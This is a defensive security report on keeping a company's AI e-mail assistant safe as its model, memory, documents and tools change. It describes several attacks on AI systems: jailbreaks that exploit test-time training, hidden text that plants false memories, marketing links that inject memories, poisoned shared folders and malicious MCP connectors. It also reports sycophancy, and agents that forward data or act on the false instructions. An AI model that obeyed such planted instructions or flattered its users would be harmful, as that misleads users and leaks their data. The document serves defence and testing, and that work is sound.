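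The update reached everyone by Friday 25 April. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, a ChatGPT user could have used the old model, the new one, the new one with a different system prompt and then the old one again, all under the name GPT-4o. If a company had tested GPT-4o in ChatGPT that Friday, its results would have been for a model that was no longer in use there by Tuesday.

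OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it proactively. It has since promised to explain even small updates, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics look good. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone manipulated the ratings. Ordinary users helped push the model in a direction OpenAI did not want by voting honestly for answers they liked.

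### Updates within a conversation

Some researchers want models to learn while people use them. In test-time learning, software trains a model on the text it has just received, to adapt it to the current task. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) built a chat service that did this after each message and tested what an attacker could do with it.

Their service left the main model's weights alone and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the model's behaviour. It answered each message $q_t$ using the adapter's current state, $\phi_{t-1}$, and then updated the adapter:

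$$\phi_t = U(\phi_{t-1}, q_t)$$

The update $U$ adjusts the adapter to make the user's message more predictable to the model, and doesn't use the model's answers. The service discards the adapter when the conversation ends, so an attacker can't poison the model for other users. But the attacker can choose what the model learns before making the real request.

Feng and colleagues prepared a 12-message attack sequence for each of 100 harmful requests. Each sequence started with something harmless, moved towards the request in small steps and made it outright in the last message. The service trained on only the first 11 messages. Another model then scored the final answer from 1 to 10, and the attack counted as successful if the score was at least 7.

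Gradual escalation can jailbreak a model even if its weights never change. The researchers therefore ran every sequence twice with the same messages and settings, once with updates on and once, as a control, with updates off.

| Model | One answer, updates off | One answer, updates on | Ten samples, updates off | Ten samples, updates on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 72% | 67% | 85% |
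| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 63% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 31% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 13% | 23% | 19% | 43% |

Updates raised the success rate by an average of 13 percentage points for a single answer and 22 points over ten answers to the last message of the same conversation. The larger figure therefore applies to an attacker who can keep regenerating the final reply, not one who holds ten separate conversations.

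The model's earlier answers also differed between the two runs of a sequence, and those answers can influence later ones. To separate this influence from the effect of the changed weights, Feng and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the final request with no conversation before it. The changed weights still increased compliance. The original model complied with 1% of the requests and the adapted model with 8%. Over ten samples, the figures were 5% and 35%.

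A replaced-text control tested whether any extra training would have loosened the model's refusals. The model still received and answered the attack messages, but the service trained it on harmless questions about the same topic, harmful messages about a different topic, or harmless instructions about a different topic. Success rates then rose or fell by at most 8 points for one answer and 11 points over ten samples, compared with the fixed model. Training on the attack messages raised the rates by 10 to 16 points for one answer and 16 to 31 points over ten samples. With only 100 sequences per model, a few points either way may be chance, but the attack text raised both rates on all four models. The text apparently has to be harmful and on the topic of the final request to have much effect.

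A filter called Qwen3Guard, which checked each message separately, flagged all 100 sequences before the final request, on average between the sixth and seventh messages. Screening worked so well partly because the messages that train the model to comply are also the ones that look harmful to a filter.

The attack messages were not written to get past a filter, so an adaptive attacker might do better, but would probably lose some of the advantage that updates give. Feng and colleagues also tried two published attacks that approach the goal through innocent-looking questions, and updates gave neither a consistent advantage. A provider would still have to measure how many innocent conversations the filter blocks.

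They also tested a detector that looks at the adapter instead of the messages. It has a list of 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, and measures how much the updates reduced the perplexity of each answer. If $\bar{D}$ is the average reduction and $S_D$ is the standard deviation, the score is

$$d = \frac{\bar{D}}{S_D}$$

A score above 0.770 counts as a warning for Qwen3-8B, the only model in this test. The detector flagged none of the 100 attack conversations, although 73 succeeded. The attack mostly made the model more willing to answer one request. Without any conversation, the adapted model complied with the request from its own sequence 8% of the time and with requests from other sequences 2.1% of the time. The score is an average over 100 different topics, so such a narrow change hardly affects it. When the researchers calculated the score after every update and used the highest,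 the detector flagged 80% of the attacks and 81% of ordinary conversations, so it could not distinguish between them.

The models were small, and the results apply only to services that train on messages as they arrive. Ruth's company can ask its supplier whether the assistant does this. If it does, the supplier should screen each message before training on it, because checking the assistant's answers would happen only after the weights had changed.

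### False memories

An attacker can use an agent's memory to make an attack last longer, without changing the model's weights. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an e-mail which falsely suggests that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to another address. An agent without memory that follows the instruction may leak one invoice. If Ruth's assistant saves the instruction as her preference, it may forward every invoice from then on, even after she deletes the e-mail.

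The assistant has to save the false memory, retrieve it later and act on it:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{saved}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{saved}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured each of these stages in *Hidden in Memory*. They hid text in documents such as news articles, legal filings and computer code, then asked six models to process the documents. An automated attacker had developed one reusable template for the hidden text, which could carry any false memory. The table shows how often the models saved the false memory when they controlled their own memory through a tool.

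| Model | False preferences and beliefs saved | False instructions about actions saved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% |

A simpler attack, which put the false memory in a fake user review, planted only 4.2% of the preferences and beliefs in GPT-5.5. All six models have successors, so the percentages may be out of date.

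The software around the model also affects the rate. For GPT-5.5, the rate for instructions about actions fell from 91.5% to 46.5% when a separate program monitored the conversation and selected what to save.

Saved memories mostly had no effect until the user asked for something related. The memory software retrieved 94% to 98% of false instructions about actions when the later request was on a similar subject, and 13% to 18% when it wasn't. When the models were given a related memory, they acted on it 60% to 89% of the time. Across all its steps, the attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of related requests, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated ones. A tester who plants a false memory about invoices and then asks the assistant to arrange a meeting will therefore probably see nothing wrong.

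Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 worked on each. They chose attacks that had already succeeded in the experiments, so the results confirm that the problem exists in real products but do not measure how common it is.

Defences in the prompt gave very uneven results. One defence, with wording refined by an automated search, told the model not to save memories when outside text instructed it to. Against attacks adapted to this defence, GPT-5.4 saved 2.6% of the false preferences and beliefs, and GPT-5.5 saved 15.2%. With a strict form of spotlighting, GPT-5.4 saved 84.0% and GPT-5.5 only 4.8%. If a provider had replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, a company using the first defence would have become more vulnerable and a company using spotlighting much less so, even though neither had changed its prompt.

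### What happens over many sessions

Yang and colleagues followed false memories for longer. They gave an agent everyday tasks, added hostile text to one tool result, and let the agent continue without further interference for up to 60 sessions. They tested five memory systems, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the model. In the first set of tests, the memory started empty, the tasks were all of one kind, and a stronger model had refined the hostile text for each memory system. In the later tests, the agent already had notes from about 50 ordinary conversations and worked on four kinds of task.

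| Memory system | Empty memory: later tasks affected | Empty memory: runs affected at least once | Full memory: later tasks affected | Full memory: runs affected at least once | Full memory: questions about the past answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 44.0% | 71.0% | 4.7% | 31.5% | 76.9% |
| Memora | 29.8% | 66.7% | 5.3% | 45.2% | 75.0% |
| Graphiti | 9.3% | 30.1% | 1.5% | 12.9% | 70.2% |
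| Letta | 46.3% | 50.5% | 0% | 0% | 65.2% |
| Mem0 | 21.0% | 39.8% | 2.6% | 21.8% | 64.4% |

The switch to mixed work explains some of the drop between the two sets of tests, but the existing notes also contributed. On mixed work, they reduced the share of later sessions in which Letta retrieved the hostile text from 55.7% to 7.9%. A test on a newly installed assistant may therefore exaggerate the danger to Ruth, who has used hers for a year, though it may be about right for a colleague who started on Monday.

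The two systems that answered most questions about past conversations were also the ones the attack affected most often. Five systems are too few to establish a rule, but *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) similarly concludes that saving and retrieving memories more readily helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more openings. It also finds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover attacks on memory.

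Tests that stop after one session can miss most of these attacks. When the agent used Graphiti and started with an empty memory, it did what the attacker wanted in only 4.3% of the sessions in which it first read the hostile text, but in 30.1% of runs it did so at least once later. Ruth's tester should therefore plant the hostile e-mail, close the session, and then ask about invoices or price agreements in several new sessions.

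Removing a false memory is also harder than it looks, because deleting the original note would leave any copies in place. When an agent acts on a false memory, the software may save a record of what it did, and this copy of the hostile content gives the agent another reason to do it again. In the tests with refined text, 37% to 63% of the later sessions that retrieved the hostile content retrieved such a copy, usually together with the original.

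Companies already try to plant memories in AI assistants for commercial gain. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in e-mail traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that told an assistant to remember the company, typically as a trusted source. Most were in links behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a message already filled in that asks for a summary and tells the assistant to remember the company.

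Microsoft says the success of these attempts varied between assistants and over time. But the method avoids any defence that relies on marking text from outside sources, because the instruction arrives as the user's own message. A paper supplier could use such a button to make Ruth's assistant recommend it over its competitors for months. She can delete the entry if she thinks to check her saved memories.

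### Shared documents

A false memory usually affects one person's assistant, while a document in a shared folder can affect everyone's. If a supplier with access to the folder adds a page saying that his firm no longer needs purchase orders, every buyer who asks about it may get the wrong answer. Dehghantanha points out that such poisoning can be silent and delayed, because it has no effect until someone asks a relevant question.

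Folder permissions limit who can plant a hostile document, and the company can remove one from the index. But if an assistant has already read the document and saved a note about purchase orders, the note stays in the assistant's memory after the document is removed. An investigator who finds a hostile document therefore also has to find out which users' assistants retrieved it and search those assistants' memories.

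### Tools that change after approval

A company that approves a connector is trusting its publisher for as long as it uses the connector. The publisher can offer a harmless, useful connector, wait until enough companies depend on it, and then release a malicious version. An attacker who takes over the publisher's account can also release a malicious version.

How quickly a change arrives depends on the settings. According to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026), MCP servers set to use the "latest" version fetch new code every time the agent loads. Skills, which are files of written instructions for an agent, usually stay the same until someone updates them by hand. A company can choose a fixed version of an MCP server instead of the latest one and test it. However, the security firm AIR claims in *Plugin4Shell* that, in four popular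 coding agents, attackers could replace a trusted plugin with a malicious one even when the user had fixed the version.

Fixing the version of a tool does not help when the tool runs on the publisher's machines. The assistant sends a request over the internet and gets a result back, but the company never sees the code. In November 2026, OX Security, which sells software security products, published a study of 542,207 open-source components. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the study found that 67% of MCP servers ran on infrastructure that the publisher controlled, so outsiders could not verify the code. OX could identify a source owner for only 70% of the servers, compared with 93% of packages on npm, a widely used library of JavaScript code.

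It isn't clear whether the 67% refers to all the servers in the study or only to those OX flagged as suspicious. Another OX figure, that 82% were malicious in the first version it saw, makes sense only for the flagged servers. If the 67% has the same base, it is weak evidence about ordinary connectors. OX also has an interest in making the problem look large. Whatever the exact percentage, customers can't inspect code that runs only on somebody else's computer.

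Servers can also change hands. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that OX found no marketplace vetting across 15,465 public MCP servers, and that some of the servers' addresses used expired domain names. Anyone who registers one of these names can answer the requests that agents still send there and return any results and tool descriptions they choose.

The 82% figure is a reason not to rely too much on watching for changes. If it is roughly right, most malicious servers were malicious from the start, and a company that compared each new version of such a server with the first would be using a malicious version as its baseline. Ruth's company therefore has to examine a connector both before and after approving it. For the few tools that handle price agreements or send mail, it would do better to run a fixed copy on its own machines, where a reviewer can read the code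 and nobody else can replace it.

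## Testing a system that keeps changing

Ruth's company can't repeat all its tests every time someone edits a prompt or the supplier releases a new model. It has to decide which changes make the old results unreliable and how much testing to do after each one.

### When to test again

A test result applies to one combination of model, instructions, tools and settings, so the company needs a record of it. Dehghantanha lists the parts that an agent's security depends on most: the model's weights and system prompt, the software that runs and restricts the tools, the store of passwords and access keys, and the software that builds the document index. The record should include the version of each part, the filter thresholds, the sampling settings and what each access key allows.

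CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European policy research centre, sorts the changes that can alter a system's risk by whether they affect the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards or the people responsible. CERRE proposes these categories for regulators, but they also work as triggers for re-testing. For Ruth's assistant, the list might look like this:

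| What changes | Example | Tests to repeat before release |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A new version, further fine-tuning or a compressed copy | All the regression tests, plus an adaptive attack |
| Instructions and tools | An edited system prompt or a new connector | Permission tests, and attacks through every place where outsiders can write |
| Safeguards | A different filter threshold | Tests of the filter alone, then attacks on the whole assistant |
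| Memory and documents | New memory software, or a folder newly open to suppliers | Tests of who can retrieve what, and attacks that last several sessions |
| People | A new member of staff who approves outgoing mail | A trial of the approval step with hostile requests |

Even a compressed copy of the same model needs testing. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) that nobody can yet reliably certify that a model keeps its safety training after compression or fine-tuning.

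Staff edit documents all day, so the company can't retest the system after every edit. CERRE describes draft guidance that would help, written for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. Its criteria are whether a software update introduces new routes for an attack, makes new kinds of attack possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. A supplier who corrects a price in a shared document does none of these things, but giving that supplier permission to edit the folder for the first time introduces a new route for an attack.

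A change can also cause a failure in a part that nobody touched. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. If an update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients, the second receives different estimates from those its developers validated it on, and may give worse warnings. Similarly, better search software could give Ruth's assistant hostile documents that the old software never found, so the company has to test the whole assistant even when only the search has changed.

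### The regression set

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend treating safety as something that any update might break. They advise developers to run the same tests after each round of fine-tuning, covering safety, privacy, jailbreaks and ordinary tasks, and to compare the results with those of the model they started from.

A security regression set for Ruth's assistant could start from the past attacks and harmless messages that Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping. It should include e-mails, invitations, documents and tool descriptions that contain hostile text. It should also include tests of ordinary code, and those tests must pass every time.

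Suppose the set contains 200 attacks that the developers have patched the system against. Showing that each one now works less than 1% of the time takes about 300 runs per attack without a success, or 60,000 runs for the whole set. Testers could instead run each attack nine times, or 1,800 runs in total, and measure the overall success rate.

An attack that has come back completely could go unnoticed in the overall rate, because one attack in 200 raises the average by only half a percentage point. The tester should also investigate any attack that succeeds at least three times in its nine runs. If every attack normally works 1% of the time, this rule gives a false alarm on about 1.6% of versions. It catches an attack that has returned to a 50% success rate about 91% of the time.

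### How many attempts a comparison takes

Suppose the old version's true attack success rate is $p_1$ and the new version's is $p_2$, and the tester makes $n$ attempts on each. If the attempts are independent, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

A one-sided 5% test raises an alarm when the new version's measured rate is more than 1.645 standard errors above the old one's. If nothing has changed, this happens 5% of the time. To have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real rise, the true difference must be another 0.842 standard errors above that limit. Solving for $n$ gives

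$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

For a rise from 1% to 2%, this is 6.18 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 1,800 attempts per version.

The assumption of independence matters because rewordings of one trick tend to succeed or fail together. If the attempts come in groups of $m$ and the correlation within a group is $\rho$, the tester needs $1+(m-1)\rho$ times as many attempts as if they were independent. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, a test that would need 1,800 independent attempts needs about 3,500.

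False alarms become a problem when new versions come out often. At Cursor's fastest pace of one version every five hours, or 4.8 a day, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce 4.8 × 0.05 = 0.24 false alarms a day, or about one every four days, even if security never changed. With one version a month, the same test would produce a false alarm about once every 20 months.

The tester can repeat the whole comparison after an alarm and block the version only if it fails again. If the second set of attempts is independent of the first, this cuts the false-alarm rate from one version in 20 to one in 400. But if a version's rate has really doubled, the chance of blocking it falls from 80% to 64%.

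### Small changes that add up

Suppose the attack success rate starts at 1% and each new version raises it by a tenth of a percentage point. At five hours per version, the rate doubles to 2% after ten versions, or just over two days. If each version is tested with 1,800 attempts, comparing it with the one before detects the first increase only about 9% of the time, hardly more often than it gives a false alarm when the rate hasn't changed.

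Detecting a rise from 1.0% to 1.1% with 80% power takes about 128,000 attempts per version, because halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of attempts needed. If each attempt costs 10p, that is £12,800 per version, or about £22 million a year if a new version appears every five hours. The 1,800-attempt test would cost about £315,000 a year.

The company should therefore compare each version with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor. A good reference is the last version that passed a full security assessment. The tenth version in this example has twice the reference's success rate, so the 1,800-attempt test has an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Comparing each version with its predecessor still helps the company find which update caused a sudden jump.

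A fixed reference can also reduce the testing each new version needs. If the company tests the reference enough to know its success rate almost exactly, it needs only about 800 attempts on each new version to detect a rise from 1% to 2%. But if the company adopts each slightly worse version as its new reference, it will again miss the drift. Someone with the authority to accept the extra risk should approve any change of reference.

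### A cumulative-sum chart

A cumulative-sum chart, which factories use to monitor production, combines weak evidence from many versions. Suppose the company makes 200 attempts on each version and regards a 1% success rate as normal. It would expect two successes per version at that rate, and four if the rate doubled. After each version it updates a score:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 3)$$

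Here $x_t$ is the number of successful attacks on version $t$. The 3 is halfway between the two expected counts, so the score tends to rise when the success rate is above 1.5%. The score can't fall below zero, so a long run of good results can't hide a later problem. The company investigates when the score reaches 6.

| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
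| Successful attacks | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

No single version looks alarming, because at a true rate of 1%, five or more successes in 200 attempts happen about 5% of the time. But versions 4 to 8 together had 21 successes in 1,000 attempts, and the score reached 6 at version 8.

If attempts are independent, this chart gives a false alarm about once in 400 versions, or once in 12 weeks at five hours per version. It detects a doubling to 2% after about six versions on average, or 1,200 attempts and 30 hours. This requires far fewer attempts than testing every version 1,800 times, but users have the weaker system in the meantime. The chart is also slow to detect a rise that stops at 1.1%, because the score still tends to fall at that rate. It works best alongside a check that blocks any version with a large jump in the rate.

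### Why a fixed set goes stale

Like published attacks, a fixed regression set loses value because developers train models on it and attackers switch to new methods. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add that models can memorise public tests and so appear more robust than they are.

The company can hide some attacks from the developers. If the attacks they have seen succeed 0.1% of the time and comparable hidden ones succeed 3% of the time, the repairs have probably taught the model to resist particular examples. The hidden attacks lose their value if the company keeps using them to choose between versions, because it will tend to pick a version that happens to do well on them. Every few months it can move the hidden attacks into the ordinary set and write new ones. It should also check whether its contract lets the supplier train on what customers send, because the supplier could then train on the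 hidden attacks used in testing.

New attacks make results harder to compare over time, so when the company replaces part of the attack set, it should also run the reference version on the new attacks. If the attacks' success rate rises from 1% to 3% for both the reference and the current version, the attacks have become harder to resist, and there is no sign that the model has become weaker.

Automated red teaming can supply new attacks for each release and find weaknesses that an older test misses, as the stronger version of Gray Swan's Shade did with Opus 5.

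That was a single evaluation, so it doesn't show how many faults an automated attacker would find if it ran before every release. The attacker may also keep repeating one technique, as the attackers in He and colleagues' experiments did. A company with frequent releases could run the regression set on every version and an adaptive attacker on one version a day.

### Releasing to a few users first

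Developers can release a version that passes the tests to a small share of users first, a practice known as a canary release. This limits the damage from any fault the tests missed and shows how the assistant performs in real use.

Releasing a new version to a small share of staff is a poor way to measure its resistance to attack. Suppose a company's inboxes receive 1,000 hostile messages a month and 5% of staff have the new version. Those staff would receive about 50 of the messages. The company would expect one successful attack every two months at a 1% success rate, and one a month at 2%. It would take years to tell these rates apart reliably. The tester should therefore create test mailboxes that use the new version and send simulated attacks to them.

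Ordinary measures of success don't show whether a changed system is still secure. Jackson and colleagues judged Composer's live trial by measures such as whether its edits survived, which would not reveal a rise in successful attacks. They also expect users to give feedback less often as agents take on longer tasks, so developers may need longer trials to learn as much. OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update shows that users can like a version that should not be released.

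Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend logging the conversation, the model version, the documents retrieved, the details of each tool call, what the security rules allowed or blocked, and the user's approvals. An investigator can then trace a leak to the message and model version that caused it. Blocked actions are especially useful to monitor. If ordinary code stops the assistant from sending price agreements to strangers, a rise in blocked messages may show, before anything leaks, that the model has become easier to manipulate.

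### Going back to an earlier version

The company should decide in advance what will trigger a return to the previous version and who can order it. It needs to keep the old model, system prompt, tools and settings as a set. If it restores only the old model and leaves the new system prompt in place, it may be running a combination that nobody has tested.

Restoring the old version of the software doesn't remove false memories that the new version saved. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that recovering from an incident may also mean isolating memories, changing retrieval filters or withdrawing a tool's permissions. The company may therefore need to restore the memory store to its state before the release, or at least search the entries made since then.

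The old version could also contain a weakness that the new one repaired. If so, the company can switch off the affected function instead. Ruth's assistant, for example, could still summarise her mail but not send any. A rehearsal would show how long this takes and whether the supplier still offers the old model.

### When the provider changes the model without notice

If the company built its own assistant, it can often ask the provider for a specific, dated version of the model. This prevents most unexpected changes until the provider retires that version, although the provider's filters and other software may still change. A company that runs an open model on its own machines controls the version completely. One that subscribes to a finished assistant usually has neither option, so it should ask for a contract that requires notice of changes and time to test them.

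It can also look for unannounced changes itself. Detecting a drop in security takes many runs because successful attacks are rare, but detecting a change in general behaviour takes far fewer. The tester can find harmless questions to which the model gives each of two answers about half the time, and ask them every day in fresh sessions. By the formula above, detecting a shift from 50% to 60% in one answer's share takes about 300 runs before the change and 300 after. Detecting a shift to 70% takes about 70 before and 70 after.

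A shift shows that something has changed and that the company should run the regression set, but it doesn't show that the assistant has become less secure. Seeing no shift is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because the provider could have changed how the model handles tool results without affecting its answers to these questions. The company should therefore also run some simulated attacks on a regular schedule and add the results to a cumulative-sum chart.

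### Changes approved in advance

Regulators have a similar problem, because they can't reassess a product after every update. Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the law's requirements. The European Commission's page *Article 43* states that a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. CERRE explains that this is a change that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose.

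A provider can therefore describe future changes in the first assessment. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43 explicitly excludes such changes from substantial modifications. According to the European Commission's page *Recital 128*, the provider must have assessed the changes as well as planned them. Few deployed models update their weights in use, so the general definition will probably matter more. It can cover planned replacement of one fixed model with another. CERRE considers it unclear when an unplanned replacement by a supplier would count as substantial.

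"Approved in advance" can be misleading here, because often nobody outside the company approves the plan. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, the provider carries out the assessment itself under Article 43.

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems include an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, according to the European Commission's page *Article 15*. The article names data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err, though not prompt injection. It also requires providers to limit feedback loops, in which a system that keeps learning takes in its own biased outputs. An update that makes a system much easier to manipulate could therefore require a new assessment. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk system that meets certain conditions in the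 Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The postponement covers Article 15 but not Article 43, so there will be little to check under Article 43 until those dates. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect another delay, because the dates no longer depend on when technical standards are ready. Most systems in use before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, which gives some providers a reason to avoid redesigning them.

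An assistant that answers purchasing e-mails is probably not high-risk, but it would become high-risk if the company turned it into a tool that ranks job applicants. The company would then take on the provider's duties. CERRE finds the law less clear when personnel staff merely use a general assistant to compare candidates, and warns that a low threshold would burden many companies. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a high threshold, were among the members that supported or contributed to CERRE's project.

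The Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE asks regulators to clarify how this applies to canary releases, in which a provider tries a new version on some of its users. High-risk systems have a separate, regulated route for such trials.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews plans for future changes to medical devices. Congress gave it this power in 2022, and the agency published final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan that describes the intended changes, how it will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. For instance, a company could retrain a scan-reading model on images from new machines if the retrained model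 still meets the accuracy limits in the plan.

The change plans mainly address whether a device remains safe and effective for its intended use. A separate section of US law covers cybersecurity. Since 2023, it has required makers of internet-capable devices to submit plans for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Unless the manufacturer also includes security tests in the change plan, a retrained model could meet every accuracy limit in the plan and still be easier to attack than the previous version.

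The company must be able to test any limit in such a plan. It cannot show that a new version meets a limit of "no increase in successful attacks", because a test that detects no increase may have been too small to detect one. A plan could instead require evidence that the attack success rate on the new version is at most one percentage point higher than on the reference version. If the true rate is 1% on both, about 1,200 independent attempts on each version give an 80% chance of showing this. A margin of 0.1 percentage points would require about 120,000 attempts on each.

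## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to release

Ruth's company may now have reports on permissions, hostile e-mails, false memories and several versions of the model, but someone still has to decide whether to switch the assistant on. An assurance case is a document that sets out the reasons for such a decision. It states a claim about the system, presents the evidence, argues that the evidence supports the claim, and lists the remaining doubts. Engineers have long written similar documents, usually called safety cases, for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft.

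Test reports often omit the reasoning that connects the results to the claim they are meant to support. For example, three thousand failed attacks support a claim about price agreements only if the attacks tried to get the system to agree to a price, used routes available to an attacker, and targeted the version the company plans to run.

### A case for the e-mail assistant

"The assistant is secure" is too broad a claim to defend. Suppose the company wants the assistant to summarise mail and answer suppliers' questions, and has put CaMeL-style limits on whatever leaves the company. Its main claim could be that an outsider who sends e-mails and invitations, or edits a shared folder, cannot make the assistant send him a price agreement, although he may sometimes make it mislead Ruth. With invented figures, the case might look like this:

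| Claim | Why it should hold | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant cannot send a price agreement to anyone who may not read it | Code checks the origin of everything in an outgoing message or invitation | Code review; 20,000 runs with a script in place of the reading model, and no leaks | Staff may file an agreement without its label |
| The assistant cannot open a colleague's mailbox | The mail server checks Ruth's own permissions | Penetration test; hand-made tool requests under several logins | An administrator may widen the permissions later |
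| Hostile text seldom makes a summary false | The developer trained the model to ignore instructions in outside text | An adaptive attacker made 15 attempts in each of 60 scenarios and succeeded in three | A better attacker, or a new version of the model |
| A false summary seldom leads to a payment to the wrong account | Staff phone the supplier, on a number already on file, before changing bank details | Staff made the call in all 20 trials | Staff may skip the call when they are busy |

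The word "cannot" is justified in the claims that depend on code because the testers assumed that the attacker already controlled the model. Those claims should therefore hold even if the model contains a backdoor, which the company has no reliable way to detect. The claim about summaries depends on the model, so only "seldom" is justified there. The observed rate was three in 60 scenarios, or 5%, and the 95% upper bound for similar scenarios is about 12%.

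### How a reviewer would attack it

A good reviewer looks for ways the claim could be false even if all the evidence is true. The code checks outgoing messages and invitations, but the reply window also displays pictures. Ruth's browser fetches each picture from the address in the reply, and an address can carry text. A hijacked assistant could put a price in the address, and the browser would send it outside the company without anyone sending a message or clicking a link. The 20,000 clean runs did not cover this route. The company has to block outside pictures and test again.

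Next, the reviewer might search the document store for ten prices from the agreements. If the prices also appear in old, unlabelled spreadsheets and e-mails, the code won't protect those copies. The company can label those files, or it can narrow the claim to labelled agreements and admit that the prices may still leak from other files.

She should also ask to see every test run. If the developers tried four system prompts and reported only the best result, three successful attacks in 60 scenarios makes the system look safer than it is. She might ask which attacker they used, since the stronger version of Shade broke Opus 5 far more often than the earlier version did. Staff made the phone call all 20 times, but that result is still compatible with them skipping it about one time in seven.

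If the supplier has replaced the model since the tests, the evidence about summaries is out of date, but most of the evidence about code still applies.

The most useful question may be which test result would have stopped the company from releasing the system. If nobody can name one, the tests did not influence the decision.

### Comparing the risk with what the use can tolerate

David C's advice is that a system which can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. To apply it, the company has to say how much risk it can tolerate. For frequent, minor harms it can add up the expected yearly loss:

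$$R=\sum_h n_h\,p_h\,L_h$$

For each kind of harm $h$, $n_h$ is the number of attempts a year, $p_h$ is the share that succeed and $L_h$ is the loss from each success. If 12,000 hostile messages a year reach the assistant, 0.5% of them produce a misleading summary, and each misleading summary wastes £50 of staff time, the annual loss is £3,000.

This sum is a bad guide to severe harms because $p_h$ can rise sharply against a better attacker. OWASP warns testers not to dismiss a rare, high-impact outcome just because they seldom saw it. An average over different harms can also mislead. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, part of NIST), describes planting five tasks for an agent built on a Claude model from late 2024. One task was to send a harmless e-mail to a stranger, and another was to steal the user's five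 largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, and 80% when the testers allowed 25 attempts. The model is old, but averaging a harmless e-mail with a ransom demand can still mislead.

For a severe harm, the company can instead assume that the attack succeeds and ask whether it could bear the loss once. If it couldn't, either code must prevent the harm or the assistant shouldn't have the function that makes it possible.

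The company should set its limits before it sees the results, because a team that has just measured 5% will be tempted to find 5% acceptable. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) likewise tell developers to set risk-tolerance thresholds and to update their risk assessments for each go/no-go decision. Suppose Ruth's company will accept £20,000 a year in minor losses and no single loss above £100,000. It is considering three uses.

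The company can release the assistant for summarising and sorting mail. In this use the assistant can't send anything, and the reply window blocks external images. The worst likely result is that Ruth believes a false claim about a supplier's bank details and nobody makes the phone call to check them. The company's largest ordinary payment is £60,000, and it could bear a loss of that size once.

The function that answers suppliers needs tighter permissions. If a rival got the price agreements, the company might lose £2 million in its next negotiations, so a low attack success rate is not enough to justify release. The company releases this function only with fixed plans and the code that checks outgoing messages. It removes open-ended requests such as "Do whatever this customer needs", and Ruth has to approve any reply that makes a commitment about prices.

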